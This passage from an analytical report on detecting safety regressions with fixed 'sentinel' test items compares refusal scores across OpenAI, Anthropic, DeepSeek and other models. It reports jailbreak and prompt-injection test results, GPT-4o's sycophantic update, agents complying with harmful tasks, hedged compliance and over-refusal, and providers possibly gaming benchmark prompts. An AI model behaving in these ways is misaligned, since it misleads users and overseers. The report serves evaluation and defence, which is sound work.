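The coding scores are too close to rank the models confidently, and Sonnet 5's slightly higher refusal rate came with more failures on permitted work. On the computer tasks, Opus 5's refusal rate was 12 points higher than Opus 4.8's, though the two were level as coding agents. A result from one agent harness may therefore not hold in another.

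We would need results for each request, not just these averages, to know how many sentinel candidates the tests contain. A refusal rate of 89% could mean that Opus 5 always refused about 54 of the 61 coding requests and always obeyed the other seven, in which case most of the requests would be good sentinel candidates. It could also mean that the model obeyed each request about one time in nine, in which case none would be.

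*Section 8*, an unofficial online summary of Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, gives chat and coding scores for two models. Opus 4.6 gave harmless responses to 99.27% of single-message chat requests and refused 83.31% of the malicious coding requests. Mythos Preview gave harmless responses to 97.84% of the chat requests and refused 96.72% of the coding requests.

The coding test covers misuse of software, while the chat test covers many policy areas in seven languages, so the 16-point gap for Opus 4.6 mixes the effect of the tools with the effect of the topics. The harness also varied within the coding test. According to *Claude Code*, another page of the same summary, Sonnet 4.6 had the reminder about malicious files but Mythos Preview did not.

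However, the two scores moved in opposite directions. Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6 in chat, almost entirely because of requests about illegal drugs. It did better as a coding agent, where earlier models had failed on requests to create ransomware. A tester who saw only the chat scores would have missed that improvement, and could also miss a later model getting worse as a coding agent if its chat score stayed level.

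In newer tests of models operating a computer through its graphical interface, Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of help even towards chemical weapons. But Anthropic also reports that Opus 5 continued to refuse in a test that asked models to run online influence campaigns as agents. Influence-campaign tasks like these are promising candidates for agent sentinel items.

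The experiments are good evidence that testers can't monitor agent behaviour with chat items alone. They are much weaker evidence of how often a current model obeys an agent version of a request that every model refuses in chat, because none of the experiments started from such requests. Testers have to convert the chat items into agent tasks and run them to measure that.

### Converting one chat item into an agent item

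For example, the user in a chat item might ask where to buy a forged passport in a false name, and every model in the cohort might refuse. The passport task in AgentHarm can serve as the agent version of that item.

The chat and agent versions have the same harmful aim, and the user states it equally plainly in both. If the agent version left out the word "fake" or added a cover story, the model might comply because of the disguise rather than because it has tools. The agent version does have to turn the request into an instruction, so the user tells the model to find a seller and place the order, and supplies a name and date of birth.

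The tester then has to add to the item everything that the chat version lacked. The agent needs tools for searching, opening web pages and sending email, along with imitation search results that lead to a seller. It also needs the real product's system prompt, because a gentler or stricter one could change the result. The item also includes a limit on the number of steps and a setting for whether the model may reason before it acts.

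The converted item also needs a matching harmless task, such as reporting a lost passport. If the model can't complete the harmless task, its failure to order a forged passport may only show that it can't use the tools.

In agent tests, the grade depends on what the agent did. AgentHarm's partial scores are useful for comparing how much harm different models can do, but a sentinel item needs a clear pass or fail. The table gives one possible rule for deciding between them.

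| What happens in the run | Grade |
|---|---|
| The agent declines before calling any tool | Pass |
| The agent searches for a seller, then declines | Pass, recorded separately |
| The agent emails a seller to order the passport, then tells the user it can't help | Fail |
| The agent tries to email a seller, but the tool returns an error | Fail |
| The harness crashes or cuts the run short | No grade; run again |

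A stricter tester could count the search in the second row as a failure. Recording those runs separately keeps the pass rule stable and may give an early warning, because a model that used to decline at once and now declines after two searches has changed. The fourth row prevents an agent from passing only because it made a mistake while trying to comply. If only completed orders counted as failures, an agent that tried to place an order but got the address wrong would pass.

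Finally, the tester has to check that every current model passes the converted item, because it is a new item and the chat version's perfect record doesn't carry over to it. If the tester runs it ten times on each of six current models and sees no failures in the 60 runs, then by the rule of three the average failure rate across those models is probably below 5%, which is a reasonable start. If several of the models fail it, the item may still be useful for comparing them, but it can't be a sentinel. Those failures wouldn't be regressions either, because no earlier model had reliably shown the behaviour in that harness.

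A tester who skipped this step would get frequent false alarms. Suppose healthy models fail converted items 10% of the time, close to the rate at which current Claude models fail the malicious coding requests. A 50-item set with an alarm at two failures would then raise a false alarm on 97% of releases. To reduce that to about 1%, the tester would have to raise the threshold to 11 failures. The alarm would then detect a six-percentage-point rise in the failure rate only 17% of the time, while a set of true ceiling items would usually detect a rise of that size.

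The same check is necessary whenever the harness changes, which may be more often than the model changes. If a developer releases a new model and a new system prompt together and a sentinel item fails, either could be the cause. Testers can investigate by running the previous model in the new harness. If the previous model also fails, the harness is probably responsible, and if it passes consistently, the new model has probably lost the behaviour. An agent run costs more than a chat reply, so a tester may run this comparison only for items that have failed.

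## What developers' successive safety reports show

OpenAI and Anthropic run some of the same requests on new models and earlier ones, and publish some of the comparisons in the system cards released with their models. By late 2025, each company had a set of plainly harmful requests on which its newest models scored close to 100%. OpenAI stopped publishing results from its set, while Anthropic kept running and reporting its own.

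### OpenAI's move to harder tests

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers two sets of requests for content that OpenAI forbids, such as hate speech and advice on committing crimes. OpenAI's recent models were close to perfect on the older set, called the standard evaluation. OpenAI described this set as "relatively saturated", judged it no longer useful for detecting small changes, and planned to stop publishing the results. The newer set, Production Benchmarks, consists of harder, multi-round conversations that resemble real use.

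On the harder set, gpt-5-main, the fast version of GPT-5, scored below GPT-4o in several categories, and the declines for threatening hate speech and exploitative sexual content were statistically significant. OpenAI's researchers read the sexual outputs and judged them low in severity. On the standard set, OpenAI mentions only small differences, which it attributes to noise. This fits the earlier calculation that items of medium difficulty reveal a mild, general decline sooner than ceiling items do.

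OpenAI's later cards give no results for the standard set. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) mentions it only to explain why OpenAI introduced the Production Benchmarks. After finding grading problems in two other tests, which measure whether a monitor can follow a model's reasoning, OpenAI first announced that it would drop them from future cards, then said in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) that it had also stopped using them internally. It doesn't say whether it has stopped using the standard set internally, so its staff may still be running it, but people outside the company would not learn of a new failure unless OpenAI chose to report it.

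The Production Benchmarks can't fully replace a sentinel set, because OpenAI built them around cases that its models were not yet handling well, which excludes requests that every model had always refused. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5's reasoning version scored 99.5% to 99.9% on its jailbreak test, and has since replaced that test with a harder one based on long conversations.

OpenAI also tests new models on ordinary traffic, mainly to check for worrying regressions. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, it took real conversations with the previous model, removed identifying details, had the new model rewrite the final reply, and graded the new replies automatically. Nearly every reply passed, with an estimated 99.9534% free of forbidden harassment, so this test is also close to its ceiling.

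Ordinary traffic contains very few of the worst requests. If one conversation in 100,000 included a request for help with child abuse, a sample of 100,000 would contain about one. A model that began complying with half of such requests would raise the overall failure rate by only 0.0005 percentage points, but ten different sentinel items on that subject would produce at least one failure 99.9% of the time. Replayed traffic is better for finding changes in common behaviour that nobody thought to write a test for.

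For GPT-5.5, OpenAI also replayed coding sessions from inside the company, using a simulator in place of the tools. Its monitor rated 0.01% of final replies at the second-highest severity level for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Thinking, and none at the highest. Some minor faults were more common in GPT-5.5, such as ignoring a user's limits on which code to change. A sentinel set limited to serious misconduct would have missed these faults, and a tester would have to decide whether they matter enough to need their own items.

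OpenAI has also changed its training method, which can affect results on test items kept for years. It trained earlier models either to help fully or to refuse. With GPT-5, it introduced safe-completions, which train the model to help as far as OpenAI's safety policy allows, for example by answering at a general level and leaving out dangerous detail. A grader that searches for a refusal phrase could mark such an answer as a failure and raise a false alarm. OpenAI grades whether the output is unsafe, which works for both kinds of model.

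### Anthropic's decision to keep its saturated tests

Anthropic reported when it released Claude Opus 4.5 that its single-message tests were nearing saturation, for both harmful and harmless requests, and that it planned to add harder cases. Its system card for Opus 4.6 described the tests as nearly saturated but "still helpful for identifying clear regressions", which Anthropic could then correct during training. Anthropic kept the old set and added an experimental one with rewritten, less explicit requests. Opus 4.6 gave harmless responses to 99.18% of these, so the harder set was also close to saturation from the start.

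The same card contains a small but direct example of a nearly saturated test catching a fault. Early in Opus 4.6's training, Anthropic noticed that the model was refusing too many harmless requests. It traced the problem to prompts with images and reduced it in later training. The finished model refused 0.68% of the harmless requests, so the final score does not reveal the earlier problem.

Published scores probably understate how often these tests are useful, because a fault that a developer finds and fixes before release may never appear in a system card. Anthropic doesn't say how large the increase was, or whether another test would have revealed it. The fault was also over-refusal, not a loss of refusals. The example is still good evidence for running ceiling items during training, when developers can correct a regression most easily.

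Anthropic similarly recommends, in its engineering guide to testing agents, moving tests into a regression suite once an agent has learned to pass them. It suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, because early changes to an agent tend to have effects large enough to detect with a small set of tasks. As an example, Anthropic cites Descript, which makes a video-editing agent and regularly runs separate suites to measure quality and catch regressions.

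This advice is about agent products in general, and most of its examples concern whether the agent does its job. But it could also help safety testers, who can't tell from a perfect record what it would take for a model to fail an item. If an item came from a harder test or a bug report, models have failed it before, so testers know that failure is possible and roughly what kind of model fails. OpenAI's Production Benchmarks could supply such items as its models learn to pass them.

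In September 2026, Anthropic replaced its multi-turn test for influence operations with one that generates ten conversations from each of 16 scenarios. The new test covers the old subjects and adds less obvious tasks, such as debugging code for a deceptive campaign. It is also graded more strictly, because partial help towards a harmful outcome now counts as a failure. The wider coverage may well justify the change, but scores from the two tests are not comparable.

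### Anthropic's scores from Opus 4.1 onwards

Anthropic has published harmless response rates for single-message requests since at least 2025, but they can't be plotted as one line because they come from different versions of the test. Each column of the table is one version, named after the model whose card reported it. Where a card separates scores with and without a product's system prompt, the table gives the scores without it.

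| Model | Opus 4.1 card | Opus 4.5 card | Opus 4.6 card | Mythos Preview card | Fable 5.1 card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 97.27% | | | | |
| Opus 4.1 | 98.76% | 99.14% | | | |
| Sonnet 4.5 | | 98.87% | 97.95% | | |
| Haiku 4.5 | | 99.31% | 98.70% | | |
| Opus 4.5 | | 99.78% | 99.69% | | |
| Opus 4.6 | | | 99.64% | 99.27% | |
| Mythos Preview | | | | 97.84% | |
| Mythos 5 | | | | | 97.09% |
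| Fable 5 | | | | | 96.94% |
| Sonnet 5 | | | | | 96.67% |
| Opus 5 | | | | | 96.34% |
| Fable 5.1 | | | | | 94.67% |

Scores within a column are comparable, but a model's score can differ between columns even when the model hasn't changed. Opus 4.1 is the simplest case. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), published with the model, reports a score of 98.76% on an English-only test. Anthropic later added five languages and reported 99.14%. The English score was still 98.76%, and the average over the six languages is exactly 99.14%, so the whole increase came from the added languages.

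The next update, for the Opus 4.6 card, affected some models much more than others. Anthropic added Hindi and a category on high-yield explosives, and Sonnet 4.5's score fell by 0.92 percentage points while Opus 4.5's fell by 0.09. Sonnet's score fell in all six of the earlier languages, and its Hindi score was close to its average, so the new prompts must have caused the fall. Because the effect varies so much, nobody can convert old scores to the new scale by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

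Anthropic could avoid this problem by also reporting each model's score on the prompts that had not changed since the previous card. The English results for Opus 4.1 happen to work this way, and they agree to two decimal places. A fixed group of sentinel items would do the same even if the rest of the test changed with every release.

Small differences within a column may also be noise. Anthropic gives Opus 4.6's score a margin of 0.05 points either way. If that is a 95% interval, it implies about 55,000 independent responses. But Anthropic translated about 6,000 handwritten prompts into each language, and a model is likely to treat two translations of a request alike. If the translations added no independent information, the margin would be about 0.15 points. The 0.05-point gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 is therefore not evidence of a regression.

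In September 2026, Anthropic scored Fable 5 and Mythos 5 separately, with their safeguards off. The two appear to be the same model with different safeguards, so the 0.15-point difference between their scores is probably ordinary variation. Fable 5.1 scored 1.67 points below Opus 5, which is too large a gap for variation of that size to explain.

The harmless response rate also means little without the over-refusal rate. In the Opus 4.6 system card, the models with the best scores on harmful requests refused harmless requests most often.

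| Model | Harmless responses to harmful requests | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 99.69% | 0.83% |
| Opus 4.6 | 99.64% | 0.68% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 98.70% | 0.26% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 97.95% | 0.09% |

With only four models, this pattern could be a coincidence, and the September results follow it less closely. But Fable 5.1, which had the lowest harmless response rate that month, refused none of the harmless requests. A developer that wants fewer needless refusals may accept some extra failures on borderline harmful requests. That trade-off would not so easily explain failures on requests that every earlier model refused, so scoring those requests separately would help readers distinguish a deliberate trade-off from a regression.

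### The fall in Mythos Preview's score

The largest drop within one version of the test before September 2026 came with Claude Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic again reported both the ordinary and the harder single-message tests, this time in an appendix. According to *Section 8*, the unofficial summary cited in the previous section, Mythos Preview scored 1.4 points below Opus 4.6, almost entirely because of requests about illegal and controlled substances.

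A large loss in one category lowers the average only slightly. Anthropic's test covered 16 policy areas by September. If the April test also had 16 areas, all of equal size, a 1.4-point fall in the average caused by a single area would mean about 23 more failures per 100 requests in that area.

Anthropic did not find this decline with a retained ceiling item, because illegal and controlled substances was a new category in that card. It could see the decline because it also ran Opus 4.6 on the new requests. A developer that still has its old models can therefore use a test written today to check whether a behaviour was better a year ago. Outside testers can do this only while the old model remains available, so saved items and results are more useful to them.

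The case also shows that old ceiling items can miss a regression completely. If Anthropic had rerun only its existing categories, Mythos Preview would have scored about the same as Opus 4.6. More old items would not have helped, because none of the old categories covered drugs.

It is less clear whether sentinel items about drugs would have caught the decline if Anthropic had written them earlier. Opus 4.6's score fell from 99.64% to 99.27% when the test changed, so it probably failed some of the new requests, which would then not have qualified as sentinels. Mythos Preview might have failed those same requests or ones that Opus 4.6 always handled safely, and category averages don't show which.

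The problem may also be less serious than it appears from the numbers. Mythos Preview may have failed as Fable 5.1 did in the injection example, by refusing the explicit request and then giving practical detail meant to reduce harm. Anthropic had seen this pattern in earlier releases too. A sentinel item on drugs would need a request for which any practical detail is plainly wrong, such as a request for instructions for making a drug to sell.

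Later models don't show a clear recovery. Illegal substances account for most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, so models were still failing in the same category in September. All five models in the September card scored below Mythos Preview's 97.84%, but the scores aren't directly comparable because Anthropic had updated the test in the meantime and the last two columns of the table have no model in common.

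The cards published in between mostly compare each release with its recent predecessors. Anthropic judged Opus 4.8 generally as good as Opus 4.7 or better, and Opus 5 comparable to Opus 4.8. It described Mythos 5, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 as similar to its previous models. Each judgement could be fair even if scores were slowly declining. If five releases in a row each scored 0.3 points below the one before, every comparison might count as "similar", but the total fall would be 1.5 points. Comparing every release with one fixed reference model on unchanged items would reveal such a decline.

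Anthropic's consumer app recovers most of the loss through its system prompt.

| Model | Without a system prompt | In the Claude app |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |

Without the system prompt, Fable 5.1 has the lowest score of the four models, but in the app it is practically level with the best. A tester who compared it with Opus 5 would find a regression without the system prompt and an improvement in the app. Both results are correct, but the regression matters to businesses that build on the model without their own safety instructions, while the improvement matters to people who use the app. A regression suite therefore has to run its items in each setting the developer offers, as with the agent harnesses in the previous section.

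### Near-perfect scores that fell with GPT-5.5

In the card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI compares it with three earlier reasoning models. On four tests, GPT-5.4 had scored at least 99.8% and GPT-5.5 did worse.

| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection attacks in connectors | 64.9% | 97.1% | 99.8% | 96.3% |
| Extremism, Production Benchmarks | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92.5% |
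| Non-violent crime, Production Benchmarks | 99.0% | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Self-harm requests with images | 98.4% | 98.6% | 99.9% | 98.7% |

Some declines are to be expected in a comparison limited to tests where the previous model was almost perfect, because its score left little room for improvement and may have been partly luck. GPT-5.5 fell back only to about GPT-5.2's level on non-violent crime and on self-harm requests with images. OpenAI reports that the declines on the image tests were not statistically significant.

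The score fell further on the connector test, where the failure rate rose from 0.2% for GPT-5.4 to 3.7% for GPT-5.5. Connectors link a model to services such as email, and the test uses prompt injection attacks, which hide instructions in the material the model reads there. If each response either passes or fails, a score of 99.8% requires at least 400 responses, so GPT-5.5 must have failed at least about 15, while GPT-5.4 might have failed one. Chance alone would rarely produce such a difference, unless many of the test's attacks are variants of one another. A 200-item set that raises an alarm at four failures would detect a failure rate of 3.7% about 94% of the time.

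Even so, this is only a borderline example of a regression from behaviour shared by all earlier models. Of the three earlier models, only GPT-5.4 came so close to 100%, and GPT-5.1 had failed to resist about a third of the attacks. GPT-5.4's score may also have overstated its resistance. OpenAI said at the time that the test came from the same data it had used for training, so the result didn't show how the model would handle new attacks. GPT-5.5's lower score might reflect a change in that training, but OpenAI reports the score without comment.

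The extremism result fits the idea of a sentinel item better, since three successive models had perfect scores. But the category may have as few as 40 prompts, the smallest number that can produce GPT-5.5's score of 92.5%, which would mean three failures. If those failures had fallen at random across GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, all three would have landed on GPT-5.5 about 12% of the time, so comparing these two models alone would give little reason for concern. Across all four models, the chance would be only 1.5%, so the longer record of passes makes the same three failures much more informative.

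Even a 1.5% chance is not conclusive, because the Production Benchmarks have nine categories and the Bonferroni threshold for nine checks is about 0.6%. With 80 prompts and six failures, the chance would be 0.02%, well below that threshold. OpenAI reports that most declines on the Production Benchmarks were not statistically significant, but it doesn't say whether extremism was an exception. Running 20 or more new requests about extremism on both models would be an easy way to find out, and publishing the number of prompts in each category would let outsiders judge the result.

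Another decline was a false alarm. GPT-5.5 scored 86.8% on hate, down from 94.3%. OpenAI traced the fall to requests to translate text containing forbidden content. Its policies permit such translations, so a release rule based only on the score would have penalised the model for a fault in the test.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear. OpenAI also adjusted the system prompt. Whatever tests OpenAI ran before release had not stopped the update from reaching users.

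Sentinel items about crime or hate speech could not have caught this change, because a model can flatter its users and still refuse every harmful request. OpenAI would have needed items that test for sycophancy, such as a prompt in which a user announces an obviously reckless plan and asks for approval. Replaying ordinary conversations might also have worked, since flattery can appear in almost any exchange.

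The GPT-5 system card includes a test of this kind, in which OpenAI gave its models a fixed set of messages likely to draw out sycophancy and scored the replies, with lower scores being better. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, gpt-5-main scored 0.052, and the reasoning version of GPT-5 scored 0.040. In early trials with real users, gpt-5-main was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users.

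Sycophancy is a matter of degree, and none of the three models scored zero, so the test as a whole is not at ceiling. But every current model may already respond sensibly to some of its messages, and OpenAI could keep those to catch a repeat of the 2025 failure. Anthropic's guide similarly recommends turning failures that users report into test cases, although the first failure of each kind still reaches the public.

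## Independent tests of new releases and modified open-weight models

Developers choose which results to publish, but an outside tester can run the same requests on a new model and its predecessor. Tests of R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, give direct evidence that a new release can fail plain requests that earlier models handled safely.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the model before it

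DeepSeek had released V3, an ordinary chat model, a month before R1. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, sent both models 200 plain harmful requests from HarmBench. For comparison, they also tested two older and much smaller models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Llama Guard graded the responses. The published percentages imply these numbers of harmful responses:

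| Category | Requests | Gemma | Llama | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, drugs | 28 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 13 |
| Cybercrime | 40 | 0 | 12 | 14 | 17 |
| Misinformation | 34 | 0 | 5 | 17 | 20 |
| Illegal activity | 58 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Harassment | 19 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| General harm | 21 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| All | 200 | 1 | 27 | 36 | 60 |

In the weapons and drugs category, the three earlier models gave only four harmful responses in total. At least 24 of the 28 requests were therefore ceiling items, which all three models passed, and R1 must have failed at least nine of these items. If a tester had kept just five of the requests that V3 passed, R1 would have had a 96% chance of failing at least one.

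Items chosen to separate the earlier models would have been much worse at detecting the regression. Those models differed mostly on cybercrime and misinformation, so selection would have favoured requests from those two categories. On the 74 requests in those categories, R1 gave 37 harmful responses and V3 gave 31, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The regression was mainly in another category, and selection would have removed nearly all of that category's items.

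The evidence is limited because only three earlier models define the ceiling, the category mixes weapons with drugs, and Llama Guard makes mistakes. But chance is unlikely to explain the gap between V3 and R1. If the 14 failures on weapons and drugs had fallen at random between the two models, R1 would have had 13 or more of them about once in 5,000 times.

DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base model, the version that existed before V3 learned to act as an assistant, on new data rather than by training the finished V3 further. R1 therefore never had whatever refusals V3 learned in its later training. Marjanović and colleagues find the result unsurprising because, in their view, R1 had not received extensive safety training. R1 is still a regression, because a user who upgraded from V3 would have lost refusals that V3 had.

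Marjanović and colleagues then had R1 rewrite harmful requests as jailbreaks and tried these on all four models.

| Model | Harmful responses, plain request | Harmful responses, with attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.5% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 76.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.0% | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.0% | 72.5% |

With the attacks added, the gap between V3 and R1 shrinks to 6.5 points, which could be due to chance with only 200 requests. A tester who ran only jailbreaks could have concluded that nothing had changed. Testing only plain requests could also mislead, since Gemma had a nearly perfect record on them but no visible advantage against these attacks.

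### Losses that did not start from the ceiling

Other tests of the same two DeepSeek models gave different results. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to grade responses to four sets of unsafe tasks. It also tested OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model available only as a hosted service, to see how far the open models lagged behind.

| Test | Size | V3, safe | R1, safe | o3-mini, safe |
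|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench (laws and company policies) | 5,694 | 38.8% | 51.6% | 70.1% |
| Harmful use of a code interpreter | 500 | 82.2% | 49.6% | 95.4% |
| Help with cyberattacks | 377 | 14.6% | 7.4% | 80.9% |
| Phishing conversations | 200 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.0% |

R1 was safer than V3 on AIR-Bench, the broadest of these tests, so it can't simply be called the less safe model. Its largest loss was on the code-interpreter tasks, where V3 handled 411 safely and R1 only 248. R1 therefore failed at least 163 tasks that V3 had passed. Some of those may have been ceiling items for a wider group of models, but averages can't show how many.

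The phishing test could not have revealed a regression from V3 to R1, because V3 attempted the attack in every conversation. The cyberattack test was little more useful for detecting one, because V3 had handled only about one request in seven safely.

Zhou and colleagues also noticed that an ordinary chat model usually refuses at once, while R1 first writes out its reasoning and refuses only if that reasoning turns to safety and concludes that the request is harmful. On most of the tests, the reasoning contained more unsafe material than the final answer. Users can see R1's reasoning, so a tester who moves a sentinel item from a chat model to a model like R1 has to decide whether harmful detail in the reasoning counts as a failure. That decision affects the comparison with the older model, which had no visible reasoning to grade.

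The number of ceiling items in HarmBench depends heavily on which models are included. For Gemma alone, 199 of the 200 requests would qualify. For Gemma, Llama and V3 together, the counts by category imply that between 136 and 159 would. Adding R1 leaves between 87 and 139. If the tester had included R1 before choosing sentinel items, the set would have excluded the requests that exposed R1's regression.

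It is therefore better to define the ceiling by the models a new release is meant to replace. For DeepSeek, that is its own previous model, but for a company that replaces Gemma with R1 in a product, it is Gemma, even though another developer made it. In Marjanović and colleagues' test, that switch would have raised the failure rate on plain requests from 0.5% to 30%. A comparison with DeepSeek's previous model would show a smaller regression than the one the company's customers would experience.

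### What government institutes test

In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, using a common jailbreaking technique on openly malicious requests. R1-0528, an update of DeepSeek's R1 and the most resistant of the three, answered 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the DeepSeek models gave detailed help with 95% to 100% of requests involving phishing, malware and similar topics, compared with 5% to 12% for the American models.

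These figures are alarming, but they don't show a regression. If even the most resistant DeepSeek model answered 94% of the requests with the jailbreak, none of the three refused reliably enough for a later model to regress. CAISI's announcement gives no failure rate for the same requests without the jailbreak, so it's also unclear which requests would have made good sentinel items.

CAISI has since assessed several other Chinese open-weight models, but these assessments don't form a continuous safety record. Its December 2025 report on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking covered the model's capabilities, political censorship and popularity. Its May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro covered capabilities and cost. Neither report included results for harmful requests.

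CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) has the most detailed safety results. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten tasks that required it to develop software exploits as an agent.

As in the earlier experiments on chat and agents, the two kinds of request differed in more than the tools. The chat requests stated their malicious purpose and the exploit tasks did not, so GLM-5.2 may have treated the tasks as legitimate security research. CAISI concludes that the safeguards don't fully prevent help with offensive work when the request isn't openly malicious. To find out whether the tools mattered, CAISI would have to state the same malicious purpose in an agent task.

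In July 2026, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested another Moonshot model, Kimi K3. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack a simulated company network. Here too, the published results don't show whether this is a regression, because they include no safeguard test of an earlier Kimi model.

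| Models assessed | Published | Plain harmful requests | Requests with an attack | Refusal as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | September 2025 | No rate in the announcement | R1-0528 answered 94% | No rate in the announcement |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
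| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Refused most of 30 | Refused most of 30 | Never refused in 10 tasks |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Attempted the attacks |

A small fixed set of plain requests would fill many of these gaps. CAISI already does something similar for capability. Its charts of progress over time use an item response model to combine results from current and older benchmarks, placing models from different years on the same scale. The GLM-5.2 assessment has no equivalent chart for safeguards. The 30 cyber requests could be the start of one, although a set that small would detect only large changes.

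A set of sentinel items may now be useful for testing DeepSeek's models. *Security Stress Test* reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused all the plain harmful requests in its test but failed 98% to 100% of the time under attack. Sentinel items could show whether DeepSeek's next model still refuses the plain requests, but they would not detect failures under attack, which matter most to a determined attacker.

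### The model and the filter around it

Outside tests of a hosted model can measure the provider's safeguards as well as the model itself. In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1 gave ten times as many unsafe responses as o3-mini, but a separate safeguard had rejected 44.8% of the test inputs sent to o3-mini, apparently before they reached the model. The comparison shows that the hosted service was safer than R1, but it doesn't show how o3-mini would have answered the rejected inputs. The researchers were testing a beta version and didn't know whether OpenAI would keep the safeguard in the public release.

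DeepSeek has found the same difference in its own service. According to Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025), the company tested R1 on 1,120 questions and judged it "relatively unsafe" with its external safety mechanisms turned off. Someone who downloads the weights gets R1 without those mechanisms. Passing every sentinel item on DeepSeek's hosted service would therefore be no evidence about the downloaded model.

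CAISI tested each model in the form that users would get. It ran the American models through their hosted services, including any extra classifiers their developers had configured, and ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights on its own servers with no added filter. This is a fair way to compare what a user could do with each model, but differences in refusal rates can come from the filters rather than the models' training. CAISI also warns that tests of the Chinese companies' hosted services might give different results.

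CAISI tested an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2's weights because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its own users. It reproduced Z.ai's scores on a science test and a mathematics test to check that the compression had not seriously damaged the model. Kadadekar's results showed that a compressed model can keep its quality and still stop refusing requests that the original refused. The risk is smaller at 8 bits than at 4, but CAISI could have checked for it directly by running a few dozen plain requests on both the compressed and original versions.

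### Derivatives that lose refusals on purpose or by accident

Deliberately removing a model's refusals can make it perform worse and behave quite differently, according to *Guardrails Under Test*, a commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy at West Point. If the modified model's name includes a word like "uncensored", a failed sentinel item only confirms that its refusals were removed.

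The items are more useful when a modified model isn't labeled as modified. Someone could upload one under a neutral name, or a company could build a product on one without telling its customers. The tester would need a good grader, because some of these models open with a refusal and then supply everything the user asked for. The Center calls this hedged compliance, and string matching would pass it because of the opening refusal.

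Accidental losses are harder to notice, because the maker of the modified model has no reason to mention them. DeepSeek published R1-70B, a smaller reasoning model made by distilling R1 into Meta's Llama 3.3. Zhou and colleagues compared R1-70B with the original Llama.

| Test | Llama 3.3, safe | R1-70B, safe |
|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | 52.9% | 46.0% |
| Harmful use of a code interpreter | 70.4% | 43.2% |
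| Help with cyberattacks | 27.1% | 22.3% |
| Phishing conversations | 4.0% | 0.0% |

R1-70B was less safe than Llama on all four tests. It was also no more willing to answer harmless requests, fully answering 94.8% of the harmless prompts in an over-refusal test, compared with 96.8% for Llama. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning inadvertently damaged Llama's existing safety training. This matches the laboratory experiments on harmless training data, but here a major developer had released the model publicly.

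The loss varied by category. On AIR-Bench, R1-70B scored more than 20 points below Llama in several categories, including security risks and operational misuse, but 11 points above it for hateful and toxic content. A sentinel set containing only requests for hate speech would probably not have revealed the loss.

A broader set would have had a good chance of detecting the damage. R1-70B must have failed at least 13% of the AIR-Bench prompts that Llama handled safely. If it failed sentinel items at the same rate, a set of 50 with an alarm at two failures would have detected the damage about 99% of the time. The true chance is probably lower. Llama passed only about half of AIR-Bench and may have refused many of those prompts only weakly, whereas a tester would choose items that Llama refused every time.

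### Silent changes in hosted models

A company that uses a model through a hosted service can't inspect the weights, and the provider can change them without notice. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes several ways a provider might do this, such as serving a compressed version or sending some requests to a cheaper model. The provider could also recognise benchmark prompts and answer only those with the advertised model. Sentinel items copied from a well-known public benchmark would be easy to recognise.

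Detecting a change is difficult because honest providers run the same model with different settings and software. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual responses that the advertised model would be unlikely to write at any temperature. In tests on 26 honest services, each running one of two open-weight models, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% per service. When a provider answered 10% of requests with a substitute model, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings.

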